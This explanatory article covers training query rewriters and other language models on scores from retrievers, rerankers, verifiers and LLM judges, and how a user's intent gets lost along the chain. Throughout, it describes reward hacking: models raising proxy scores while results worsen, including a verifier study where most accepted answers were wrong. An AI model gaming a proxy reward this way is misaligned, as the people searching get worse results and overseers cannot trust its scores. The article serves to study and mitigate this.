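# Training language models to satisfy downstream programs instead of people

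## What it means to train a model for a program instead of a person

Many language models write text that goes to another program before any person sees a result. Developers often train these models on the program's response, such as a search engine's score for a rewritten query or the outcome of running generated code. This training is cheap and tends to improve whatever the program measures. But the person who made the original request may never see the model's text and has no say in what counts as good text.

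Suppose a parent types "quiet laptop for school" into a shop's search box. A language model rewrites this as "fanless laptop silent cooling college student". A retriever, the program that fetches candidate documents for a query, pulls a few hundred product pages from the catalogue. A ranker sorts those pages by estimated relevance, and the parent sees the top ten. If the child is nine and the budget is small, adding "college" makes the results somewhat worse for the parent, even though it may raise the retriever's scores.

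The language model in this example is a query rewriter, which turns a person's search request into a different query for a search system. The retriever and the ranker are its machine consumers, meaning programs that receive a model's output and whose responses developers use to train it. The chain is the whole sequence from the parent's need through the typed request, the model and the machine consumers to the list on the screen. Intent is what the person wants from the request, including unstated constraints such as the child's age. Intent drift is a change in the output that makes it serve a different need from the one the person had. Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models for Information Retrieval*, describe a similar problem called "concept drift", in which a rewriter adds detail from the model's broad knowledge and some of it is off target.

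The approach emerged in 2017 in work on search and question answering. Nogueira and Cho (2017), in *Task-Oriented Query Reformulation with Reinforcement Learning*, treated a search engine as a black box and trained a neural network to choose query terms that made the engine return more of the relevant documents. Buck, Bulian and colleagues (2017), in *Ask the Right Questions*, placed a question-rewriting model between the user and a question-answering system and trained it on the quality of the answers the system returned. They called this an instance of "machine-machine communication".

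### What each program returns

A retriever returns a list of documents, usually with a matching score for each. Older retrievers count the words that the query and document share. Newer ones turn both into vectors (long lists of numbers) and compare the vectors. The retriever searches the whole collection, so the comparison must be fast and is fairly crude. A ranker returns an ordering of documents. Many systems also have a reranker, a slower and more discriminating model that reorders a short list from the retriever.

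A compiler translates source code into a form that a computer can run. It returns either a runnable program or a list of errors, which a developer can reduce to pass or fail. A pass means that the code obeys the rules of the programming language, but the code may still not do what was asked. Unit tests check this more directly by running the code on known inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a Fibonacci function, which must return 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10. The reward is usually 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails, though some developers give partial credit.

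An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade another model's output. It returns a grade, a choice between two outputs, or marks against a rubric, which is a checklist written for the particular prompt. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request to suggest museum artefacts. It begins with a countable item (exactly five artefacts) and then lists matters of taste, such as whether the language stimulates curiosity.

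Developers can use any of these returns as a proxy reward, a measurable score that replaces the person's own judgement in training. A model is reward hacking, also called specification gaming, when it raises the proxy reward without doing what the designers meant the reward to measure.

### How a score changes a model

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example outputs. People can write the examples, but the downstream program can also select them. For instance, a developer can sample a dozen rewrites of each query, send them all to the retriever, and fine-tune the model on those that scored best. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, tested a version of this method that kept only outputs with correct answers. Sampling from the model as it improved worked much better than reusing samples from the starting model, and most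 of the advantage appeared late in training.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates outputs, each output gets a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This suits a model whose output feeds another program, because training needs only a score from the downstream program, not access to its internals. Zhu and colleagues point out that a query rewriter is an intermediary, so no error measure applies to the rewriting alone. Reinforcement learning also gets around this problem.

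The standard objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\big]$$

where

- $x$ is an input, such as the parent's query, drawn from a training set $\mathcal{D}$, and $y$ is an output, such as a rewrite;
- $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model produces $y$ when given $x$;
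- $r(x,y)$ is the reward, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs and over the outputs the model samples for them;
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model as it was before this stage of training;
- $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the model's own outputs, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part;
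- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the price of parting.

The second term, $\beta$ times the divergence, is the KL penalty. It charges the model for moving away from the reference model's output distribution.

How much the penalty restrains a model depends heavily on $\beta$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact solution, in which each output's probability is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. If the rewards of two rewrites differ by 0.2, then with $\beta = 1$ the optimum multiplies the reference model's odds in favour of the higher-reward one by about 1.2. With $\beta = 0.04$, the value *DeepSeekMath* used, the factor is about 148. Real training runs stop short of the optimum, but they are pushed towards it equally strongly whether or not the 0.2 difference matters to the person searching. That person's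 intent can affect the optimum only through $r$ and whatever good behaviour the reference model already has.

Lambert reports that many builders of reasoning models removed the penalty as training runs got longer and their rewards became less prone to over-optimisation. That argument seems sound for a program that checks a numerical answer, but much weaker for a reranker.

Two algorithms dominate the reinforcement learning. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), uses each output's "advantage", which is how much better it did than expected. It limits each update by clipping, which removes the incentive to change an output's probability further in that step once it has moved in the rewarded direction by more than a set fraction. A second network, the value model, predicts the expected reward. It is typically about as large as the model being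 trained, so it adds heavily to the memory and computing required.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, does without the value model. It samples a group of outputs for the same input and scores each against the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of outputs in the group, $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$ and $A_i$ is its advantage. *Understanding the Behaviors of Environment-aware Information Retrieval* (2026) applies this to query rewriting with a reward called nDCG@10, which depends on how high the passage known to be correct ranks in the first ten results. A rewrite earns 1 if that passage ranks first, 0.5 if it ranks third and 0 if it isn't in the first ten. If four rewrites of one query earn 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.35,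 so the advantages are roughly +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training then makes the first rewrite more likely and the last one less likely.

Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify tiny differences between scores, which matters when a machine consumer gives finely graded scores. If a reranker gave the four rewrites 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49, the advantages would be the same as before, even though a gap of 0.01 may be noise. Researchers have proposed dropping the division because it introduces bias. Lambert notes that dropping it weakens the signal from hard problems where only one or two attempts succeed.

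Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the KL-penalised objective without any reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution so that the model can learn straight from pairs of outputs, a better one $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$. Write $\rho(y)$ for the ratio $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the factor by which training has raised or lowered the probability of an output $y$. DPO then minimises

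$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w)-\beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the pairs, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The effect is to raise the probability of the better output relative to the worse one, with the largest corrections on pairs that the model currently has the wrong way round. In the original work people chose the better output. Nothing in the mathematics requires a person, and Zhu and colleagues describe rewriters whose developers sorted good rewrites from bad ones by ranking score. The pair records only which output won, so a rewrite that won by a hair counts as much as one that won easily.

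### The contrast with human preferences

The objective above comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the first ChatGPT. In RLHF, people look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model to those choices, typically on the assumption that

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

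so that a one-point lead in reward corresponds to a 73% chance of being the preferred answer. The fitted $r$ then goes into the KL-penalised objective, and training proceeds as before.

The optimiser works the same way wherever $r$ comes from. An RLHF reward model is an imperfect summary of human judgements, and the model being trained can exploit its errors. Those judgements usually come from paid labellers with no stake in the request, but the labellers do read the answers, and the reward model exists to predict which ones they would choose. Engineers built the shop's retriever to find product pages. Training uses its scores to grade the wording of queries, which nobody designed it to do, and no labeller has to read the rewritten query at any stage.

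### Whose judgement is in the score

How worrying this is depends on what the program's number is based on. Sometimes the program applies labels that came from people. Nogueira and Cho rewarded recall, the share of the known relevant documents that the search engine returned, so a rewrite that raised the engine's matching scores but fetched the wrong documents received no reward. Human-written unit tests work the same way. But labels can involve less human judgment than the word suggests. In one of the datasets Nogueira and Cho used, the relevant documents for the query "Sea Turtle, Diet" are the paragraphs in the "Diet" section of Wikipedia's article on sea turtles. A label also applies to the request as written, so it accounts for the parent's budget only if somebody thought to include it.

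In other systems the score reflects behaviour, such as what people clicked or watched. *CoRe* (2026) describes a query rewriter in the search system of a major short-video platform, which its developers retrained and redeployed every week for more than five months. Logged user behaviour determines which videos count as good results, and the platform's own relevance model scores each rewrite against them. This brings real users back into training at a scale no labelling project could match, but their behaviour has to be interpreted, since people can click only on what the system showed them and they click for many reasons. The logs are also hard to get outside the companies that own them.

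In the remaining case, the program supplies only its own estimate, as when a reranker or an LLM judge scores an output without using any human label or behaviour for that output. The estimate may be good, but its errors are systematic. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. Labellers' random mistakes tend to cancel over many examples, but a judge's consistent bias pushes every update in the same direction. *QReason* (2026) bases one reward on the order that a fixed reranker produces. It adds another, computed from passages already labelled relevant, because a rewriter trained on the reranker alone may overfit to its preferences.

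The categories overlap in practice. *CoRe* combines behaviour with a model's estimate, and a judge that uses a human-written rubric reflects some human judgement. When assessing a system, it helps to know which parts of the score would change if the person's intent had been different.

### Why builders choose programs

Cost is the obvious reason. Lambert puts a piece of human preference data at about a dollar or more in 2026, and a piece of AI feedback at less than a cent. Reinforcement learning needs many scores. *DeepSeekMath* trained on about 144,000 questions with 64 sampled outputs for each, or about nine million scores in one pass. Those scores would cost about $9 million at a dollar each and less than $100,000 at a cent each.

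Programs can also usually score outputs faster than people, although they can still be slow. Buck and colleagues ran 100,000 training steps with 64 questions in each, and waiting for the question-answering system took up most of the training time. Human graders could not have kept pace. A fixed program is also repeatable. With the same document collection, a retriever normally gives the same query the same score each time, so a developer can compare two versions of a rewriter fairly. LLM judges are less repeatable, and Lambert cites several studies that found them inconsistent.

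The best argument for machine consumers is that they measure something people can't easily see. Which of two query rewrites is better depends on the retriever that receives them. Keywords work particularly well with retrievers that match words, according to Zhu and colleagues, while other systems do better with a whole invented passage that answers the question. A labeller comparing the two side by side would mostly be guessing, and would probably favour the one that reads better. Running both through the retriever shows which one finds the documents. *STORM* (2026) trains a rewriter entirely on this signal, using the retriever's scoring of the keywords the model generates and no human-written rewrites.

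## Tracing where a person's intent can be lost

A retriever's score can show which of two query rewrites finds more documents but still leave out something the searcher cares about. The searcher's intent can be lost at any hand-off from one step to the next, so it helps to list the hand-offs before training.

### Mapping the chain

For each hand-off, the builder records what arrives, what score comes back, which fact about the person is missing, and whose choices determined what counts as a high score, such as those of the labellers or the team that chose the training data.

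Suppose someone types "gluten free birthday cake no oven" into a recipe site. They are cooking in a rented room with a fridge and a hotplate. The guest has coeliac disease, so even traces of wheat matter, and the party is tonight. The searcher didn't mention the disease or when the party is. The site is invented, but its parts are ordinary.

| Hand-off | What arrives | Score returned | Who set the score | Missing fact |
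|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to query rewriter | "gluten free birthday cake no oven" | None | Nobody | The guest has coeliac disease; the party is tonight |
| Rewriter to retriever | "easy gluten-free celebration cake no-bake" | Similarity of query and recipe | Engineers who trained the retriever on old searches | "No oven" is a hard limit and not a taste |
| Retriever to reranker | The rewrite and 200 recipes | Estimated relevance | Labellers who rated recipes against queries | The kitchen has only a fridge and a hotplate |
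| Reranker to person | Ten titles with photos | Click or no click | The searcher, and the team that counts a click as success | Whether the guest could eat the cake |

The map should also list side inputs, such as a saved dietary profile or an earlier conversation, because these can contain facts that the query lacks. The builder can test the map by changing one fact and following the change down the rows. If the searcher had an oven, the typed query would change, and the rewrite and scores probably would too. If the guest didn't have coeliac disease, nothing would change, so that fact was lost at the first row. The builder should also mark which row supplies the training signal. If it is the reranker's score, the rewriter gets no feedback from clicks.

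### What the request leaves out

Write $H$ for a fact about the person, $X$ for the request, and $Y$ for anything the chain makes from the request. The mutual information $I(H;X)$ is the amount, in bits, by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $H$. If $Y$ depends on $H$ only through $X$, the data processing inequality holds:

$$I(H;Y)\le I(H;X)$$

Together, $X$ and $Y$ provide $I(H;X)$ information about $H$, the same as $X$ alone, because $Y$ adds nothing once $X$ is known. The pair also provides at least as much information as $Y$ alone, so $I(H;Y) \le I(H;X)$.

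Suppose 30% of the people who type the cake query are cooking for someone with coeliac disease. The other 70% type the same words, so no rewriter or reranker can use the query alone to distinguish the two groups. A good model may have learned the 30% figure and may favour recipes that warn about contaminated oats. That is a sensible default for everyone who types the query, but learning which group this searcher is in requires another signal $S$, such as a saved profile or the answer to a follow-up question, which raises the ceiling to $I(H;X,S)$.

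The inequality also limits how much information a proxy reward can carry about what people want. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, model a designer who encodes preferences in a message of $k$ bits, from which the system builds its proxy. The proxy holds at most $k$ bits of information about those preferences. If the designer picks pairs of outputs without reference to the preferences, each labelled comparison adds at most one bit, so 10,000 comparisons supply at most 1.25 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, optimising such a proxy ends in catastrophe when the agent is very capable and the environment is complex. A recipe search leaves far less room for catastrophe, but the same limit on information applies.

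### When the score measures something else

Retrieval can lose a constraint even when the searcher states it clearly. If the query includes "no oven", a retriever that matches words will give recipes that begin "preheat the oven" a higher score because they contain "oven". The score accurately measures word overlap, but the searcher needed recipes that don't use an oven.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt sorted such mismatches into three types in 2022, a scheme that *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) adopts. Misweighting means that the score covers the right qualities but gives them the wrong weights, as when "birthday" counts as much as "gluten free". An ontological error means that the score uses the wrong quantity to measure the right idea, such as clicks to measure usefulness. A scope error means that the score measures too narrow an area, such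 as only the recipe page when the problems start in the kitchen.

More training doesn't help with any of these. According to *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), Wang and Huang proved that an agent optimising a score with finitely many dimensions must under-invest in the qualities the score omits.

### What one standard deviation of score buys

Even if every score measures roughly the right thing, errors accumulate along the chain. Let $V_0$ be a rewrite's value to the searcher, $V_1$ its fit to the typed request, $V_2$ the rating labellers would give its results, and $V_3$ the reranker's score. Rescale each to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and assume that each is a noisy copy of the one before:

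$$V_i = c_i V_{i-1} + \sqrt{1-c_i^2}\;\varepsilon_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the correlation across link $i$, and the errors $\varepsilon_i$ are Gaussian and independent. The correlation between the two ends is the product $c_1c_2c_3$. If each link has a correlation of 0.8, the two ends have a correlation of 0.51. The information about the searcher's need falls from 0.74 bits after one link to 0.22 bits after three.

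The best estimate of $V_0$ given a score of $v$ is $0.51v$, so a score one standard deviation higher predicts about half a standard deviation more intent. If two rewrites differ by one standard deviation of score, the higher-scoring one is still worse for the searcher about a third of the time. A developer who samples 16 rewrites and keeps the top scorer gains 1.77 standard deviations of score on average and 0.90 of intent. That gain is still worth having, and in this model harder selection always helps the person on average, but intent rises only about half as much as the score.

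Multiplying the links' correlations assumes that their errors are independent. If labellers overrate showy cakes and the reranker overrates them further, the errors compound. When nothing is known about how the errors relate, two links at 0.8 are compatible with any end-to-end correlation from 0.28 to 1, and three links with anything from −0.35 to 1. A team could therefore validate each of three links at 0.8 and still have a final score that correlates negatively with what the searcher wants. The only way to rule this out is to compare the final score directly with what the searcher wants.

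The model also assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies a measure equal to the true goal plus an independent error. With normally distributed errors, the correlation between measure and goal among the top scorers fades extremely slowly. With a power-law error whose tail is thicker than the goal's, it turns negative, so further selection does harm. The paper's rough guide for thick-tailed errors is to keep at least a fraction $\sqrt{c^{-2}-1}$ of candidates, where $c$ is the overall correlation. That is about half the candidates at 0.9 and 14% at 0.99, and keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. At 0.51 the formula gives more than 100%, so by this guide no selection is safe. Under the Gaussian model, the advice at the same correlation was to pick the best of 16, so a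 builder who knows only the correlation can't tell which advice applies.

Finally, the correlations describe the rewrites on which someone measured them, and training produces different ones.

### Goodhart's law in four variants

These failures are usually called examples of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure loses its value as a guide once people start aiming for it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

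- Regressional Goodhart is selection for noise. Anything that picks high scores also picks lucky errors, as in the Gaussian chain. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and regards this as the easiest variant to beat, because Bayesian estimation can discount the score. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that no inexact measure escapes it.
- In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds. The score may rest on a simple rule that fitted ordinary cases, or the relationship may really be different out there. Adding detail to a five-word cake query may help, while adding it to an eighty-word query may not.
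- Causal Goodhart comes from intervening on something that merely went along with success. In old logs, searches containing "easy" may have ended well because the people who typed it wanted simple recipes. A rewriter that adds "easy" to every query copies the word without the reason.
- Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. Recipe publishers who learn that "no-bake" ranks well can put it in the title of a cake that needs forty minutes at 180 degrees.

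The variants often occur together, and the remedies differ. Discounting a high score corrects for noise but does nothing about a publisher who lies.

### Errors that training can exploit

Suppose the reranker gives a high score to any page containing "no-bake", including pages where only the icing is unbaked. Rewrites that fetch those pages earn more reward, so training makes those rewrites more common.

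Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this makes the model worse. Their verifier is a program that accepts or rejects each output. Let $p$ be the share of outputs it accepts and $q$ the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct output, the share of correct outputs is $p(1-q)$, which falls whenever

$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}$$

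The left side is the correctness lost as accepted outputs become less likely to be correct, and the right side is the correctness gained from more acceptances. The reward is $p$ alone, so it can keep rising even while correctness falls. In a small simulation, the outcome depended on the share of accepted outputs that were wrong at the start. At 10%, correctness improved along with the reward. At 30%, correctness improved and then declined, and at 50% it fell throughout.

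The same thing happened with a language model trained to replace digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct. After the model was trained with GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% of all answers were correct.

Moya and colleagues prove that, in general, even a careful engineer can't tell from the training logs whether a verifier is accepting wrong answers. They compare two worlds with the same verifier. In one, every accepted answer is correct, and in the other some are wrong. Training uses only the verifier's verdicts, so every sample, gradient and reward follows the same distribution in both worlds, and no monitor that reads only those records can tell them apart. Labels from outside the training process can reveal the difference. When the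 researchers checked a random quarter of accepted answers for true correctness and used the results to adjust training, correctness reached 95.2%.

For the cake search, this means somebody has to read some recipes to find out whether the reranker is wrong about "no-bake", because a dashboard of reranker scores can't show it.

### Outputs the score was never fitted to

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of what happens under sustained optimisation against a reward model. Human labels were too expensive for the experiment, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled pairs of outputs in place of human labellers. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score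 rose and then fell.

Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where best-of-$n$ means sampling $n$ outputs and keeping the proxy's favourite. The constants $a$ and $b$, which differ between the two methods, describe how fast the gold score first improves and how fast the improvement spoils. The peaks fall at $d=a/2b$ and $d=e^{a/b-1}$. Larger proxies had smaller $b$, and more training data also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance.

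Noise alone can't explain the fall in the gold score. With Gaussian noise, optimisation effort divides between real value and noise in proportion to their variances, which at a correlation of 0.51 means 26% and 74%, so the gold score would still rise. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. As training continued, the model's outputs moved away from those the proxy was trained on.

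The experiment tests only one link. Its gold standard was a model rather than people, and the researchers note that any gap between the labels and what people actually intend would be additional. In the cake example, they tested something like how well the reranker fits its labellers. They did not test the part involving the hotplate.

DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fitted DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard. Quality still declined after correcting for response length, which such training tends to exploit.

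How far is it safe to push, then? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tie the answer to the amount of preference data. If $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

so $K$ should grow in step with $\log M$. A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. The returns to data are meagre. By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only 40%. The formula fitted their experiments well, although for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm did about equally well, and the gold standard was again a model. Their theory also assumes that the errors come from having too little data. If the labellers never considered ovens, more of their labels won't bring ovens in.

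### When a KL penalty fails

The usual protection against this is the KL penalty, on the theory that a proxy stays accurate near the outputs it was built on. The evidence that the penalty helps is weak. In the 2022 experiments, it worked like stopping training early, and the gold score at a given divergence was no better with it than without it. Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their settings, but a later test had a similar result. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a model against an LLM judge that graded without reasoning first, both without a penalty and with four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. Evaluation with a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking in every case.

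*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) adds a mathematical reason for doubt. It splits the proxy reward into true value plus error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential, some models get an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model, while being no more useful than it. Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$. Training could raise the chance of an error above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a thousand, which would increase the average reward by more than 1 with a divergence of only about 0.006. With a threshold of a million, the same increase takes a divergence of about 0.00001. The KL penalty stays small because it averages over all outputs, and outputs with such large errors remain rare.

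This proves that such models exist, but not that training will find them. The same paper shows that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, loosening the penalty increases true value without limit. The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed, and a bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case. A rewriter trained on nDCG@10, which can't exceed 1, is therefore safe from this failure, though the score can still misjudge what the person wanted. A rewriter trained on a raw matching score summed over query words may not be safe from it.

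Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing KL with Rényi divergence, a related measure that penalizes large increases in an output's probability more heavily. The KL solution multiplies each output's probability by an exponential function of its reward. The order-2 Rényi solution instead uses a multiplier proportional to how far the reward exceeds a threshold, and zero for outputs below it. For a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, a given limit on Rényi divergence then caps the proxy reward. They show that best-of-$n$ selection stays under control too. However, capping the proxy reward doesn't make it reflect the person's intent more accurately.

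*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that KL control in general limits how far the model can follow a bad proxy but does not repair the proxy. A KL penalty can even make results worse. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a setting in which training without the penalty was reducing the share of wrong answers among those the verifier accepted. Raising $\beta$ to 0.3 undid this and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821, because the penalty held the model to its original mix of right and wrong answers. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers updates towards regions where the proxy is accurate instead of towards the starting model.

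A KL penalty seems like a reasonable, low-overhead precaution when the starting model already serves people well, but it shouldn't count as evidence that the person's intent was preserved.

### When the program and the model adapt to each other

Most of these results hold the scoring program fixed, but engineers on a live site also retrain the reranker. Retraining helps when it uses fresh human labels. Extrapolating from their curve, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total movement $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model each time, would add $b\,d\log k$ to the final gold score. The split would not change the loss from noise.

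Retraining on clicks is riskier. Suppose the rewriter has drifted towards "no-bake cheesecake" and rarely surfaces cakes steamed on a hotplate. Steamed cakes then get few clicks, so the next reranker scores them lower and rewards the rewriter for avoiding them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a simple loop in which recommendations gradually changed the user's own preferences, and found that optimising the measure could harm the real goal. Tests on a fixed dataset miss this because the data don't react to the algorithm.

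If the two programs retrain only on each other's outputs, they get no new information about the person, and the data processing inequality applies to the whole loop. The rewriter and reranker can agree more closely, perhaps in wording that no cook would use, while the results get worse for the person with the hotplate. The map needs updating after each retraining, especially the column for who set the score, because after a few rounds the rewriter has partly set it.

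## Training a query rewriter on search results

Search makes it easy to train a model on a program's response. The rewriter writes a query, the retriever runs it, and the reward depends on how high the right document ranks in the results. Rewriters trained this way have done very well, even beating queries written by people. But in most of this work, someone had to decide beforehand which document was right.

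### One training round

Suppose someone types "how to clean a bass" into a search engine. In the training data, a labeller has matched this query with a guide to scaling and gutting the fish. The developer samples four rewrites from the model, runs each one, and notes where the guide ranks in the results.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConvSearch-R1*, turn that position directly into a reward. Rank 1 earns 2 points, and the reward falls evenly to 1 at rank 10 and then to 0 at rank 100. Output in the wrong format costs 0.1. With invented ranks, the round might go like this:

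| Rewrite | Rank of the labelled guide | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "how to scale, gut and fillet a bass" | 1 | 2.0 | +1.52 |
| "cleaning a freshly caught bass" | 10 | 1.0 | +0.17 |
| "how to clean a bass at home" | 55 | 0.5 | −0.51 |
| "clean bass guitar strings and fretboard" | Not in the first 100 | 0 | −1.18 |

The advantages come from the GRPO formula, with a mean reward of 0.875 and a standard deviation of about 0.74. After the update, more of the model's rewrites will mention gutting and fewer will mention strings. If the person who typed the query plays bass guitar, the update has made the only helpful rewrite less likely.

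The same four results could also supply preference pairs for DPO. Four different rewards give six pairs, and the developer can run all the searches before training starts. But a fixed set of pairs goes out of date as the model's wording changes, while reinforcement learning runs new searches throughout training. Zhu, Wang and colleagues used batches of 128 questions with eight rewrites each, or 1,024 searches per batch. Six passes over the roughly 45,000 questions in one of their datasets take about 2.2 million searches.

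The reward also has to separate bad rewrites from worse ones. Under nDCG@10, the four rewrites would score 1, 0.29, 0 and 0, so the third would get no credit for ranking the guide higher than the fourth did. If none of them put the guide in the top ten, all four would score zero and the model would learn nothing from that round. In ConvSearch-R1, the graded reward worked better than two standard metrics that count only the first three results. The exact shape of the reward curve mattered little, perhaps because dividing by the standard deviation rescales small differences. Linear, exponential and reciprocal versions averaged 65.1, 64.1 and 64.6 on the same dataset.

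A small untrained model may rarely find the right passage, so many developers warm it up first. Zhu, Wang and colleagues showed the model an example, kept the rewrites that put the labelled passage first, and fine-tuned the model on those. They tested it on TopiOCQA, a dataset of conversations that change topic, using BM25, a standard retriever that matches words. Their main metric, MRR@3, averages one divided by the passage's rank and counts anything below third place as zero. It rose from 8.8 (out of 100) to 14.8 with the warm-up alone, 32.6 with reinforcement learning alone and 35.2 with both. Llama 2, an older model, depended much more on the warm-up, scoring 35.1 with it and 13.5 without it. The researchers attributed this to trouble keeping to the output format.

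### Where the score comes from

A developer can take the score from several places in the chain. Ma, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Query Rewriting for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, take it from the very end. Their system, Rewrite-Retrieve-Read, has a rewriter with 770 million parameters, the Bing search engine, and a language model such as ChatGPT that reads the results and answers the question. Only the rewriter changes during training. Before the KL penalty, its reward is

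$$R=\mathrm{EM}+\lambda_f F_1+\lambda_h\,\mathrm{Hit}$$

Here EM is 1 if the answer exactly matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise, and $F_1$ measures how many words the two share. Hit is 1 if the retrieved text contains the reference answer and −1 if it doesn't. The two $\lambda$s are weights.

Unlike a rank, this reward is based on what the person receives. But a correct answer is weak evidence of a good query if the reader could have answered without searching. Mao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found in *RaFe* that the language model Qwen-max correctly answered 75% of the questions in TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, without search, and 80% with search results for the original question.

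RaFe takes its own signal from a reranker. If a rewrite $q'$ of the typed query $q$ fetches a set of documents $D'$, its score is

$$S(q,q')=\frac{1}{|D'|}\sum_{d\in D'}M(q,d)$$

where $M(q,d)$ is the reranker's estimate of how relevant document $d$ is to $q$. The reranker compares the documents with the person's own words and not with the rewrite, which is a simple and valuable safeguard. In one of the paper's examples, a poor rewrite turns a question about a pagoda's height into a question about its location. The new results may fit the rewrite perfectly, but they should score badly against the original. The safeguard can't help the bass player, because pages about fish and pages about guitars both fit the typed words.

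Rewrites that score above the average for the whole training set count as good and the rest as bad. Mao and colleagues used these verdicts in DPO and in KTO, a related method that requires a verdict on each rewrite instead of pairs. They also tried PPO with the raw scores. None of this required labeled documents. Building the feedback for 30,000 examples took 0.67 hours, compared with 78 hours for feedback based on a language model's answers. The reranker's feedback also worked better than a crude check on whether the retrieved documents contained the human-labeled answer, so feedback that uses human labels isn't necessarily better.

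The gains depended on how the system used the rewrite. On Natural Questions, another question-answering dataset, replacing the original query with a rewrite raised answer accuracy from 51.4% to 51.6% at best. Pooling and reranking the results of the original query and two rewrites gave 52.9%, compared with 51.5% for reranking the original's results alone. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, the same approach raised accuracy from 43.2% to 46.8%. Mao and colleagues attribute the weak replacement results partly to rewrites that changed the intent of hard questions. One rewrite turned "the cross on a letter t" into a "cross-like symbol", which points a search engine towards symbols in general. Keeping the original query's results limits the damage from such a rewrite but requires one more search.

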